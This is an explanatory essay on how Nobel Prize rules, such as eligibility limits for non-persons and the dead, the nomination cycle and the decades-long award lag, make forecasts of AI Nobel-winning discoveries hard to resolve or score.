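# Nobel Prize eligibility rules and award lag as obstacles to forecasts of AI Nobel discoveries

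## What an AI Nobel forecast claims and how the prize works

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, forecast in *Import AI 458*, an issue of Clark's newsletter, that in April 2027 a team of humans and an AI system would make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize. Swedish institutions have awarded Nobel Prizes in most years since 1901 for work in physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine. There are also prizes for literature, peace (awarded by a Norwegian committee) and, since the late 1960s, economics. Because the Nobels are the best-known awards in science, people who want to say how good AI will become at science often predict a Nobel-level discovery by a certain year.

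Clark's forecast is hard to prove wrong because it sets a date for the discovery but not for the prize. If April 2027 passes without an obvious breakthrough, the forecast could still be right, since the importance of a result can take years to show. Ten more years without a prize would not disprove it either, because a later award could still confirm it unless everyone who might have shared the prize had died (the rules exclude the dead). Outsiders also cannot check whether the discovery has been nominated in the meantime, since the committees keep nominations secret for 50 years.

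### Four readings of "AI Nobel"

Some of the difficulty lies in the phrase. People who talk about an AI Nobel may mean any of four things:

1. An AI laureate. A laureate is a person or organisation that a prize-awarding body formally names as a winner, and here the name would be that of an AI system. The title of Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* has this sense.
2. An AI-assisted prize. People win, for a discovery in which an AI system did a substantial part of the work. Clark's forecast for April 2027 is an example.
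3. A Nobel-level discovery, meaning one as important as those that win, whether or not it ever wins. Sam Rodriques, who runs the research lab FutureHouse, told Scientific American that an AI might produce Nobel-worthy work by 2030, if not sooner.
4. An AI merely capable of such a discovery. In 2025 Clark told Politico, in an answer that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, that systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel winners or better would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027.

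Only an AI laureate and an AI-assisted prize need the Nobel Prize in order to be checked.

The forecast that an AI will be named a laureate is much the easier of the two to check, since anyone can look for an AI on the list of winners each October. It is also less likely to come true soon, because only living people, organisations and institutions are currently eligible, and someone would first have to change or reinterpret the rules.

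After a Nobel Prize is awarded, someone must judge how much of the work an AI did to decide whether the prize counts as AI-assisted, and scientists will not agree about that. *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026) reports one reason from Stefan Hell, who won the chemistry prize in 2014. He says that finding the result is only part of a Nobel-worthy discovery, because a scientist also has to recognise that the result matters, confirm it in the laboratory and persuade everyone else. If an AI proposes a molecule among ten thousand others and a chemist sees what it is good for, someone who shares Hell's view would credit the chemist with most of the discovery, while someone who cares about where the idea came from would credit the AI.

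A claim that AI will make a Nobel-level discovery doesn't require a prize to be awarded, but someone must still judge whether the discovery qualifies. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the chemistry committee, told Scientific American that a Nobel discovery must be useful, have great impact and open a door to further understanding. At least the last two take time to observe, so there is still a wait, though a shorter one than for the prize itself.

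Forecasters also differ over how much the AI has to do alone. In 2016 Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and the chief executive of Sony AI, set researchers the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to build a system by 2050 that forms hypotheses, plans experiments and analyses data without human intervention, and that makes a breakthrough worthy of the prize. Clark's team of humans and an AI could win a Nobel without meeting Kitano's challenge, which requires the system to work alone but doesn't require it to win the prize.

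The capability claim requires only a test of what a system can do, not a prize or a discovery. It is the quickest of the four to check, provided that the forecaster names the test. Clark's 2025 version doesn't name one. It is now late 2026, and whether AI systems match the intellect of Nobel winners depends on whether one looks at hard calculations, at choosing a problem worth ten years of work, or at something else. The dates of Clark's two forecasts fall within about half a year of each other, but an agreed test could in principle settle the capability forecast next spring, while the other might stay open for decades.

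Readers can easily confuse a forecast that AI will be good enough to win a Nobel Prize with a forecast that it will win one. Ross King, a Cambridge researcher who helps to organise Kitano's challenge, told Scientific American that AI systems will almost certainly "get good enough to win Nobel prizes", whether in 10 years or in 50. His words are a forecast about capability. The article introduces them as a belief that an AI scientist might "rise to laureate status", which also depends on the Swedish institutions that award the prizes. An AI that works alone cannot make a prize-worthy discovery until it is capable of one, and a prize for that discovery would come later still. Treating a date forecast for capability as a date for the prize therefore makes the forecast much bolder than the one the forecaster made.

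### One prize year

Alfred Nobel's will made the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences responsible for awarding the prizes in physics and chemistry. It left the prize in physiology or medicine to Karolinska Institutet, a medical university in Stockholm, where the Nobel Assembly now awards it. All three prizes follow a yearly cycle with the same nomination deadline and ceremony date. An imaginary physics discovery published in April 2027 can illustrate how the cycle works.

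The discovery has already missed the 2027 prize. The statutes of the Nobel Foundation, which manages Nobel's money, limit each year's prize to nominations from the twelve months up to 1 February. The discovery therefore has to wait for the 2028 prize, for which the physics committee invites nominations in September 2027. The committee sends about 3,000 invitations, according to a member writing in The Conversation. They go to former laureates, members of the Academy, physics professors in the Nordic countries and a rotating selection of researchers elsewhere. Nobody can nominate themselves, and unsolicited proposals from outside these groups do not count.

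Under the timetable in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nomination and selection of physics laureates*, the forms must reach the committee by 31 January 2028. The committee, which nominally has five members but in practice has a few more, screens the forms and picks preliminary candidates. From March to May it asks outside experts to assess the candidates' work, and over the summer it writes a report with its recommendations. In September the Academy's physicists discuss the report at two meetings, and they may change the recommendations or propose different ones.

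The whole Academy then meets in early October and chooses the laureates by majority vote. Nobody can appeal the decision. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The nomination and decision process*, the secretary general telephones the winners straight after the meeting, and the Academy announces them at noon the same day. The laureates receive their medals and diplomas on 10 December, the anniversary of Nobel's death.

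So the imaginary discovery could win in October 2028 at the earliest, about eighteen months after it appeared. Nominators would have to see its importance within nine months, and the committee would have to be satisfied the first time it considered the discovery. If the Academy chooses something else, the discovery needs a new nomination for the following year, and this can happen many times.

The 2026 Nobel Prize announcements ran from 5 to 12 October (Hatton, *2026 Nobel Prizes*, 2026). *A list of this year’s Nobel Prize winners* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the prize money as 12 million Swedish kronor, about $1.2 million. At most three people can share a prize. In 2026, one person won the physics prize, and two, Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai, shared the chemistry prize (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026*, 2026).

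Each science prize is announced with the winners' names, a citation of about a line giving the reason for the award, and a longer essay on the scientific background. The public does not get a list of runners-up or the committee's view of who contributed what, and the committee's records for a 2028 prize would stay closed until at least 2078. Anyone judging whether a prize was AI-assisted will therefore have to rely on the citation, the background essay and the original scientific papers.

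### Resolution criteria

People who run forecasting tournaments and prediction markets deal with vague forecasts by writing a resolution criterion, the rule for deciding whether a forecast came true. A usable criterion specifies the event, the deadline and the evidence that will count, and it often also specifies who decides doubtful cases. The organisers write it before the outcome is known, because afterwards everybody has a stake in how to interpret it.

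The forecast "AI will win a Nobel Prize by 2030" is ambiguous unless it says whether a prize for building an AI system counts. In 2024, half of the chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of the AI company Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Grove cites this award as a case in which AI has already played a part in prizewinning discoveries. Scientific American says the award honoured the science behind an AI system, and that no AI made the discovery. Both descriptions are defensible, but a forecaster who accepted Grove's could declare the forecast true six years early, while one who accepted Scientific American's would consider it unfulfilled.

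Scoring shows why this matters. The commonest method, the Brier score, takes the probability *p* that the forecaster gave and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and computes

(*p* − *o*)²

so that lower is better. Someone who gave 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Over many forecasts the average shows whether a person's confidence deserves any trust. Without a resolution criterion there is no *o*, and the sum cannot begin. Clark's April 2027 forecast comes with neither a criterion nor a probability beside it, which is normal for a lecture and no great fault in one, but it means that nobody can score the forecast as it stands.

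An undated forecast also can't be proved wrong, because its supporters can claim success whenever a plausible prize is awarded and say until then that it is still early. A deadline fixes this, but it can cause a correct forecast about the science to be scored as wrong. Suppose the criterion for a discovery in 2027 requires the prize to be awarded by the end of 2037. If the Academy honours the work in 2041, the forecast will already have been marked wrong. A deadline of 2077 would avoid nearly all such errors, but the answer would come too late to be useful to most of the people who asked. Choosing a deadline requires some idea of how long the prize usually takes.

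### Award lag

The award lag is the number of years between a discovery and its Nobel Prize. Researchers usually date the discovery by its publication.

The latest physics prize, for example, went to Francis Halzen of the University of Wisconsin–Madison for work on neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything without leaving a trace. Very occasionally, one strikes an atomic nucleus and produces a flash of light. Halzen proposed looking for these flashes in the clear ice of the South Pole, which led to IceCube, a cubic kilometre of ice fitted with light sensors. Fattaruso (2026), in *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics for cosmic neutrino detection*, dates the observatory's first detections of high-energy neutrinos to 2013, which makes the award lag 13 years.

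The length of the lag depends on when one starts counting. It is 38 years from 1988, when Halzen first presented the idea, and 15 years from 2011, when the detector was complete according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026). The Academy's citation mentions both Halzen's contributions to the observatory and the discovery of the neutrinos, which gives some support to an earlier start. The discovery is still the better starting point here, because the forecasts at issue put a date on a discovery rather than on a promising idea.

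If someone had forecast in 2012 that IceCube would make a Nobel-winning discovery the following year, and a careful organiser had allowed ten years for the prize, the organiser would have marked the forecast wrong in 2023, three years before the Academy proved it right. Outsiders in 2023 could not have distinguished Halzen's discovery from one that would never win, because a discovery's award lag is unknown until it receives the prize. An AI-assisted discovery made in April 2027 would start with the same uncertainty.

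## What Nobel's will and the statutes allow

Published rules determine who may win a Nobel Prize, but nobody can know in advance how long a discovery will wait for one. Alfred Nobel's will of 1895 names the fields and describes the winners he wanted. The Nobel Foundation's statutes turn the will into numbered clauses, such as §4 on sharing a prize. The Swedish government first approved the statutes in 1900, and several clauses have changed since. Each prize-awarding body also has its own regulations, which add some restrictions.

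Nobody wrote Nobel's will or the statutes with AI in mind. The rules put few obstacles in the way of a prize for AI-assisted work, but they would make it very hard for an AI to be a laureate. They don't apply to claims that AI has made a Nobel-level discovery, though someone making such a claim may want to use the same standards.

### The wording of the will

Nobel's relatives opposed the will, and the institutions he had chosen refused at first to do what he asked. The first awards came only in 1901, five years after his death, according to the Nobel Foundation's *Alfred Nobel's will*. In an 1898 settlement, which the Nobel Foundation reproduces in its statutes, some of the heirs gave up every right to protest against later "elucidations of, or addition to, the will". The people who drafted the statutes therefore had, and used, a good deal of freedom.

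Nobel wanted to reward work done "during the preceding year". Taken literally, that would limit the 2028 prize to discoveries made in 2027, and the award lag would rarely exceed a year. §2 of the statutes instead directs the awarding bodies to the most recent achievements, and to older work only if its significance "has not become apparent until recently". In practice, prizes for older work have become the norm. The clause sets no maximum age, so a discovery made in April 2027 will never be too old to win. However, if every physicist recognized its importance immediately and the Academy passed it over for thirty years, a prize would no longer fit the wording. No outsider could enforce this limit, since the statutes allow no appeals.

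The will also describes each winner as a single person. The statutes let two or three people share a prize and let each awarding body decide whether organisations can win. So the drafters did not treat "person" as a strict limit either, although they widened it with explicit clauses.

Nobel's will specifies a discovery or invention for the physics prize, a discovery or improvement for chemistry, and a discovery for medicine. An AI system is an invention, so its builders have a natural claim in physics or chemistry even if the system has discovered nothing yet. In medicine they would seem to need a discovery, but Karolinska Institutet has not applied this strictly, and it gave the 1979 prize for the development of the CT scanner.

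None of the prize fields requires the winner to have worked unaided. Johan Åqvist, a former chair of the chemistry committee, argues in Uppsala University's *It must be a game-changer* (2025) that under the will "scientific quality is the only applicable criterion". Åqvist concedes that current trends influence which nominations the committee receives, citing the 2024 award for protein structure prediction as an example. On this view, the committee has no reason to penalize a discovery because an AI found the decisive step, or to favor it because AI is fashionable.

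There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. The Jakarta Post's *Five things to know about the Nobel Prizes* (2019) says this is because applied science was in favour when Nobel wrote his will, and the contribution of mathematics to humanity was less clear than it is today. AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures in 2026, but those proofs cannot win a Nobel Prize as mathematics.

A theorem can still win if the Academy regards it as a discovery in physics. Roger Penrose shared the 2020 physics prize for proving mathematically that black holes are, in the words of the Nobel citation, "a robust prediction of the general theory of relativity". An AI's proof would probably need a similar connection to nature. The economics prize, which Nobel's will doesn't mention, offers another route, and the mathematician Lloyd Shapley shared it in 2012. A forecaster who counts Nobel-level discoveries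 instead of prizes can include pure mathematics, but should say so beforehand, because there are no Nobel-winning proofs in pure mathematics to compare new ones with.

### Publication, importance and nomination

Under §3, a written work must have appeared in print or in another form that the awarding body accepts. A nominator therefore cannot use a result that a company keeps secret. The Academy may accept a preprint or an online database, so the rule should cause little trouble for discoveries that their makers want to make public.

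§5 is more demanding, because a work can win only if "experience or expert scrutiny" has shown it to be as important as the will intends. Either is enough, and expert scrutiny can be quicker than experience, which takes years. A committee that trusted its experts could therefore honour an AI-assisted discovery within a couple of years.

Committees have often preferred to wait. Lars Brink, a particle physicist who served on the physics committee eight times, told Johnston (2019), in *Inside the Nobels*, that in 1956 the committee meant to honour the transistor, invented nine years earlier, but then decided it was too early and recommended giving no prize. The Academy overruled the committee, and the three inventors won. The chemist Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize, told Grove that AI will not shorten the wait much, because even a technique that immediately answers a thirty-year-old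 question might turn out to be "just a flash in the pan".

Someone who wants to judge whether a discovery is Nobel-level without waiting for the prize can use the same test from §5. A panel of experts would satisfy its wording as well as twenty years of experience would, though the panel might be wrong more often.

Under the nomination rule in §7, an AI system cannot nominate itself or anyone else, because it belongs to none of the groups that the Academy invites to nominate. A company cannot apply on behalf of its system either. But Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, as laureates, can now nominate other people every year, including colleagues.

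Brink told Johnston that invited nominators return about 400 of the 3,000 physics forms. The committee commissions a new report on each shortlisted candidate every year, even one it has considered before, and an eventual winner may have about five old reports on file. Reviewers also check whether the nominees were the first people to do the work. If an AI took the decisive step, the nominee may have been only the first person to understand it, and the committee would have to decide whether that is enough for a prize.

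Outsiders might wait longer than the usual 50 years to learn how the Academy decided. §10 forbids the awarding bodies to record disagreements about the final choice, and the Nobel Foundation's *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences* forbid the release of material about a named person's research while that person is alive. If a 30-year-old wins in 2028 and lives to 95, the file could stay closed until 2093. The Nobel Foundation's *Nomination archive* warns that it may omit some physics and chemistry nominations for this reason. A professor may already have nominated an AI system without outsiders knowing.

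### Whether an organisation can win

The general statutes do not forbid giving a science Nobel to an organisation, though people often assume they do. §4 leaves each prize-awarding body to decide whether "an institution or association" can win its prize. The clause is as old as the prizes, and *Sweden. Its People and its Industry* (Sundbärg, 1904) includes it in a summary of the rules.

Nothing in the Nobel Foundation's statutes prohibits science prizes for organisations, as an editorial in Scientific American pointed out. For the medicine prize, however, §12 of the Foundation's *Statutes of the Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet* provides that the Assembly does not consider proposals to give the prize to an institution or society. Scientific American's later statement that organisations are eligible for the prizes is therefore too broad.

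The Academy's regulations for physics and chemistry don't address whether an organisation can win a prize. Anders Bárány, an adviser at the Nobel museum, said in 2008 that the Academy had not decided (Cartwright, 2008, *Who will get a Nobel if the Higgs is discovered?*). It had discussed the matter in 1900, but physics had changed so much since then that he would have bet "a considerable sum" on a prize for an organisation such as the collaboration at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

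The physics prize has continued to go to individuals, even for work that involved large teams. Physics World's *Nobel's three-winner limit does not reflect modern science* recalls intense speculation in 2013 that the Higgs prize would break with this custom, but it went to two theorists, François Englert and Peter Higgs. In 2017 the Academy honoured three leaders of LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, although more than a thousand scientists had signed the papers. Ouellette, in *Winning the Nobel Prize*, quotes one of the three as saying that it was "inappropriate to give it to just three individuals". This year's prize went to Francis Halzen alone, and the blogger 4gravitons (2026), in *Congratulations to Francis Halzen!*, says he is the first sole winner since 1992. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reported that the chair of the physics committee praised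 Halzen for having led an international team.

Brink gave Johnston the Academy's reason for hesitating: "We don't want 5000 people calling themselves Nobel laureates." The worry is reasonable, because after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change shared the 2007 peace prize, so many of its contributors described themselves as laureates that the panel issued a statement in 2012 asking them not to. Still, by 2023 the Norwegian committee had given the peace prize to 27 organisations, one of them three times.

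A company could not receive the medicine prize on behalf of its AI system unless Karolinska changed its rules. The Academy could give a company the physics or chemistry prize under its current rules if it was willing to count a business as an institution or association. The peace prize offers some support for that reading, since Grameen Bank, a Bangladeshi lender to the poor, shared it in 2006. But the laureate would be the company, so a forecast of an AI laureate would still be unfulfilled. A forecast of an AI-assisted prize would be in doubt if its resolution criterion referred to a prize given to people. Such an award is unlikely, but whoever writes the criterion should decide in advance whether it would count.

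The limit of three people matters more in practice, though it was added later. The heirs' settlement of 1898 barred dividing a prize into more than three parts, but in Sundbärg's summary "two or more persons" could win jointly for one piece of work, with no maximum. Under the present §4, an award can cover at most two works and three people. Brink regrets that this has excluded people who deserved to win, and recalls that his committee took a long time to choose one or two people from each of the two teams whose discovery of the universe's accelerating expansion won the 2011 prize.

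An AI system doesn't count toward the limit of three laureates. If AI also lets small groups do what once took hundreds of people, AI-assisted discoveries may fit the limit better than the big experiments of recent decades have. The 2011 committee acknowledged contributors it could not name by describing the winners in the citation as members of their teams. The Academy could mention an AI system in a citation in the same way without changing the rules, and that would give forecasters something definite to look for.

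### Whether "person" could include an AI

In *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries*, Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, points out that the peace prize can go to institutions and associations. He asks whether the word "person" in the will might also extend to other non-human entities, such as an AI system. He thinks the answer depends partly on whether an AI is entitled to legal personhood. A legal person, such as a company, can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. AI systems so far are not legal persons.

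Legal personhood would help an AI less than this suggests. Companies were already legal persons in 1900, yet the drafters still thought institutions and associations needed a separate clause, which would have been unnecessary if every legal person counted as a "person" under the will. Karolinska also excludes institutions, whether or not they are legal persons. The natural reading is that "person" in these documents means a human being, and that anything else is eligible only through an explicit exception.

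Lacking legal personhood would not by itself disqualify an AI either. Under §9, if a winner declines the prize or fails to cash the cheque by 1 October of the following year, the money goes back into the Foundation's funds. Jean-Paul Sartre refused the 1964 literature prize and is still on the Nobel Foundation's list of laureates. An AI without a bank account could likewise be listed as a laureate if an awarding body were willing to name it.

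Heiner Linke is the only Nobel official known to have said whether an AI could win a prize. In October 2024, when Linke was a member of the chemistry committee, the astrophysicist Avi Loeb asked him whether the committee might one day recognise a machine that made breakthroughs on its own. Linke replied that the language of the prize restricts it to human recipients, according to Loeb's account in The Debrief, *Beyond Human Achievement* (2024). His answer deserves some weight because he chaired the committee the following year (Nobel Foundation, *The Nobel Committee for Chemistry*). But it was a spoken reply at a discussion forum, and the account of it is Loeb's own. Neither the Academy nor Karolinska appears to have published a decision on AI candidates.

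If an AI did all the work on a discovery, from choosing the question to checking the answer, the Academy could still honour the people who built the system, or the scientists who saw that the result mattered and confirmed it. Yaghi told Grove that the creators of such a system would ultimately get the credit. Loeb thinks such prizes would turn the Nobel into a "management recognition award" and reduce its prestige. A forecaster would have to count such an award as an AI-assisted prize, even though humans had contributed little to the discovery.

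Naming the AI would also raise a problem that doesn't arise with humans. A model that made a discovery in 2027 would be obsolete by 2047, and its developer might have replaced it dozens of times. With no rule to guide it, the Academy would have to choose between the exact version, the product line and the larger system of software and laboratory equipment around it.

A human winner could not make an AI system a laureate by giving it the prize. The Nobel Foundation stated in January 2026 that prizes cannot be passed on, as News First's *Nobel Body Reaffirms Prize Integrity Rules* (2026) reported. The winner could thank the system in the Nobel lecture and give the prize money to its developer, but the human would remain the official laureate.

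### Death before the prize

Humans, unlike AI systems, can die before winning a prize, and §4 of the current statutes excludes work "produced by a person since deceased". A winner who dies between the announcement and the ceremony keeps the prize.

The original rule also generally excluded the dead, but it allowed a prize if the person had died after somebody had properly nominated the work. FromThePage's *Letter to May Wright Sewall* contains an early English translation of the rule. Two Swedes won under this exception. The poet Erik Axel Karlfeldt received the 1931 literature prize, and Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general who died in a plane crash in 1961, received that year's peace prize. Both died between nomination and announcement, according to DW's *Nobel Prize records*.

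The awarding bodies did not have to use the exception. After Mohandas Gandhi's assassination in January 1948, the Norwegian committee considered him for the peace prize. According to *7 Things You May Not Know About the Nobel Prizes*, it concluded that he had left no suitable heirs or organisation to accept the prize, and it gave no peace prize that year. The committee might have raised the same objection to an AI system.

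In 1974 the Foundation removed the exception for nominees. On 3 October 2011, Karolinska announced that the immunologist Ralph Steinman had won a share of the medicine prize, then learned that he had died three days earlier. Read literally, the new rule made Steinman ineligible, but the Foundation's board held an emergency meeting that afternoon and let the award stand. In a statement quoted by the Associated Press (2011), the board argued that the decision to award him the prize had been made in good faith and that the situation resembled that of a winner who dies before the ceremony. The board relied on "an interpretation of the purpose of this rule", as quoted in WSIU's *Will Nobel laureate who died Friday still be honored* (2011).

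The board's decision to let Ralph Steinman's prize stand is not a close precedent for an award to an AI. An advocate for AI laureates might argue that if the board can follow the purpose of a clause against its wording, it could also decide that the purpose of "person" is to reward whoever made the discovery. But in Steinman's case the board was rescuing an announcement that Karolinska had made by mistake, about a man who had been eligible until a few days before, whereas naming an AI would be a deliberate choice.

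The practical question for an AI-assisted prize is what happens when some or all of the human collaborators die. The Academy doesn't read §4 as excluding a work because one of the people who produced it has died, though a strict reading might. Robert Brout, who developed the Higgs theory with Englert, died before the 2013 prize (Harmsen, 2014, *Scientists sound alarm over long wait for Nobel prize*), but Englert still won.

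LIGO's detectors picked up gravitational waves in September 2015, but the team announced the result in February 2016, just after that year's Nobel nominations had closed. Ronald Drever, one of the project's founders, died in March 2017, seven months before the prize went to Rainer Weiss, Kip Thorne and Barry Barish. Scientific American's *It's Time to Rethink the Nobel Prizes* (2017) criticised the January deadline's role. The blogger telescoper noted in *The 2017 Nobel Prize for Physics goes to…* (2017) that Drever had shared the Gruber, Shaw and Kavli prizes for the same discovery.

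In both cases a death changed the list of names without preventing the prize. A simple calculation shows why that is the usual result. Suppose that three people deserve the credit for a discovery, and that each has a one-in-three chance of dying before the Academy gets round to it. If the chances are independent, the probability that all three survive is

(2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%,

so the group will probably lose at least one member. The probability that all three die is (1/3)³ = 1/27, or about 4%. With only one person to credit, the chance that nobody eligible remains is 33%.

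If AI allows one scientist to do the work of a whole team, the prize may depend on how long that scientist lives. The Academy could sometimes give the prize to the system's builders instead, but only if it judged their contribution important enough. Even if the AI that made the discovery is still running, the discovery can no longer win once everyone with a good claim has died.

### Changing the rules

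The statutes can be amended under §23. An awarding body, the trustees whom the awarding bodies elect, or the Foundation's board can propose an amendment. The awarding bodies then vote on it. The Academy of Sciences has two votes, because it awards two of the prizes in the will, while Karolinska's Nobel Assembly, the Swedish Academy (which awards the literature prize) and the Norwegian Nobel Committee have one each. A proposal needs at least three of the five votes. If it affects only one awarding body, that body must also agree. The board then makes the final decision on proposals that meet these requirements.

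The Academy of Sciences would thus need the support of one other body to make AI systems eligible for every prize, while the other three bodies could pass the change without it. To make AI systems eligible only in physics and chemistry, the Academy would have to approve and find one more vote. The only period the clause mentions is four months, after which the others can proceed without a body that has not given its opinion, so in principle the Foundation could change the rule in 2027 and an AI could win in 2028.

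The will is a further obstacle to an amendment that would include AI, which nobody has tried. Such an amendment would have precedents, since earlier drafters interpreted "the preceding year" and "the person" very broadly. But institutions and associations, unlike AI systems, consist of people. According to the Academy's own regulations, Swedish law requires a public authority's permission for certain amendments to them, and a change that departed so far from the founder's words might well attract similar scrutiny.

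Admitting organisations would be much simpler. §4 already allows the Academy to do it, and Karolinska would only have to drop a sentence from its statutes. The Scientific American editorial recommended this as one of its reforms, keeping the limit of three winners but letting some of them be organisations. Thorne and LIGO's executive director, David Reitze, told Ouellette that they preferred the model of the newer and richer Breakthrough Prize, which divided its money for LIGO among more than 1,000 scientists. The Academy would have to amend §4 to copy that.

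Loeb has suggested a prize for AI systems, separate from the one for humans. This would avoid the argument over the word "person", but the Foundation has been reluctant to add prizes. The Local reports that it refused to create one for the environment and one for international development, and that a philanthropist founded the Right Livelihood Award in 1980 in response. Forecasters would also argue about whether a separate AI prize was really a Nobel.

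Allowing posthumous prizes would help old discoveries more than any other proposal. Santo Fortunato, a physicist then at Aalto University in Finland, proposed this in 2014, after he and several colleagues had shown that the wait for a Nobel was growing. He told Harmsen that many more scientists would die waiting, and that although they would gain little from a posthumous prize, it was important that their discoveries "get recognised". Sven Lidin, who then chaired the chemistry committee, objected that the prize would lose its power to attract public attention and to show that science is "something that is happening today".

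Lidin's argument is about publicity and Fortunato's is about fairness, so they don't directly refute each other. Lidin is right that a living winner can give interviews and a lecture, which has some value for science as a whole. But a prize for work done thirty years ago is already a poor way to show what is happening today, and his argument weakens as the wait grows. The Foundation has so far kept the rule against posthumous prizes.

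Under Fortunato's reform, a discovery from 2027 could win in 2090, long after its human contributors had died, so fewer correct forecasts of AI discoveries would go unconfirmed. But a forecast like Jack Clark's could never be proved wrong, because the death of the last eligible collaborator would no longer rule out a prize.

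## How long scientists wait for the prize

The Nobel statutes set no limit on how old a discovery may be when it wins, and the wait for the prize has grown much longer over the past century. In the 1950s, science laureates received the prize an average of 12 to 16 years after their work, depending on the field. By the 2010s, the average wait was 28 to 30 years.

Researchers calculated both figures by taking the prizes from some period and working out how old each winning discovery was at the time of the award. This method leaves out discoveries that have not won yet or never will, so its averages do not predict how long a new discovery will take to win.

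### How much the lag has grown

Santo Fortunato, who wants the Nobel Foundation to allow posthumous prizes, was one of six researchers who measured this growth. Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *The Nobel Prize delay*, compared the year in which laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine published their discoveries with the year in which they won. They fitted a curve to the differences:

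Δ(*t*) = *c* · e^(α*t*)

Here Δ(*t*) is the lag for a prize given in year *t*, *c* sets the starting level for the field, and α is the rate of growth. They found that α was 0.012 in physics and 0.008 in both chemistry and medicine, with margins of error of 0.002 or less. The lag therefore doubled every ln 2/α years, or about every 58 years in physics and about every 87 in chemistry and medicine. The researchers chose an exponential curve because straight lines fitted to successive parts of the data kept getting steeper.

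They also published the share of prizes with a wait under 10 years and the share with a wait over 20 years. The share between 10 and 20 years in this table is 100% minus those two shares.

| Field | Prizes given | Within 10 years | 10 to 20 years | After more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | before 1940 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Physics | after 1985 | 15% | 25% | 60% |
| Chemistry | before 1940 | 48% | 37% | 15% |
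| Chemistry | after 1985 | 18% | 30% | 52% |
| Medicine | before 1940 | 45% | 31% | 24% |
| Medicine | after 1985 | 9% | 42% | 49% |

In physics and chemistry, slow prizes mostly replaced quick ones, while the middle group changed little. Since 1985, medicine has had the fewest quick prizes of the three fields but also the fewest slow ones. In every field, more than four in five of the discoveries that won after 1985 had been made more than ten years before the prize.

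To check the trend without splitting the century into periods, the researchers used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. It gives the probability that a prize awarded in year *t* came within *T* years of the discovery as

1 / (1 + e^(−(μ + ν*t*)))

where μ and ν are numbers that the method estimates from the data. If ν is negative, the probability falls over time. With *T* set at 20 years it fell in all three fields, fastest in physics and slowest in medicine.

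The lag was still fairly short in the decades after the Second World War. Pendlebury's *From Discovery To Recognition* (1988) put the average since 1945 at about a dozen years in physics and chemistry. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*, first published in Nature in 2023, gives averages for the three science prizes over the previous decade that range from 26 years for medicine to 30 for chemistry.

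Between the 1950s and the 2010s, the average wait rose from 12 years to 28 in physics, from 16 to 30 in chemistry and from 13 to 29 in medicine. The last figure is three years above Nature's, perhaps because the two counts cover slightly different years and date some discoveries differently. With either figure, the wait in medicine has grown at a rate much closer to that in physics since the 1950s than the curves for the whole century suggest. In economics, the wait has stayed at about 30 years since the prize began in 1969.

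The wait for a Nobel Prize has varied widely throughout the prize's history. Among all laureates from 1901 to 2019, including those in economics, 25% won within ten years of their prize-winning work, 32% after 11 to 20 years, 25% after 21 to 30 years and 18% after more than 30 years. Only 5% waited more than 40 years.

Laureates have also become older, and in medicine the longer wait seems to be the main reason. Robert Redelmeier and David Naylor compared the medicine laureates of 1983 to 2015 with those of 1950 to 1982. Akst reports in *When Nobel Laureates Earn Their Awards* that the recent group was 7.6 years older on average when they won, although both groups had done their prizewinning work at about the same age.

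Becattini and colleagues extended the trend in laureates' ages to 2100. In physics, the age at the award was rising by about 0.4% a year, so someone who would have won at 65 in 2010 would win at 93 in 2100. In the Physics Today version of the study, Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2014) concluded that by 2100 potential laureates in physics and chemistry would most likely die before they could win.

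This extrapolation is a reason to worry about the trend, but it is a poor forecast. A curve that fits 110 years of prizes may not hold for another 90, and because the dead cannot win, the average age of winners cannot rise much above the age scientists typically live to. Fortunato himself told Scientific American that the growth "has to stop at some point".

### Which date counts as the discovery

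The awarding bodies do not systematically list the papers for which they give a prize, so anyone who measures the lag has to choose the dates of the winning work. Becattini and colleagues looked first at the Nobel Foundation's website. If it did not identify the work clearly, they searched the laureate's publications for the most relevant one. *The age at which Nobel Prize research is conducted* (Bjørk, 2019) uses the scientific background essays published with the prizes, but these go back only to 1995 in physics, 2000 in chemistry and 2006 in medicine. Other researchers take the midpoint of the years in which the winning work appeared.

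These methods can give very different lags, as the 2025 chemistry prize shows. It went to Richard Robson, Susumu Kitagawa and Omar Yaghi for metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals. Their research dates back to 1989, according to WBHM's *Research on metal-organic frameworks gets the chemistry Nobel Prize*, which makes the lag 36 years. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) also credited Yaghi with creating a very stable framework, which appeared in a 1999 paper. The lag is 26 years from that paper and 31 from the midpoint of the two dates. Bjørk found that physics laureates publish their winning work over a shorter span of years than other laureates do, so the methods differ less in physics.

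The choice of starting point matters much less for averages. *Sweden is calling* (Polemis and Stengos, 2021) used the publication dates of 525 laureates' winning work. *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature* (James, 2025) averaged over 712 separate papers, so a laureate with several prizewinning papers counts several times. Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* counted from the earliest key research behind each prize.

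| Count | Coverage | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polemis and Stengos | prizes from 1901 to 2008 | 17.0 years | 16.4 years | 17.2 years |
| James | winning papers published by 2010 | 18.2 years | 16.0 years | 16.7 years |
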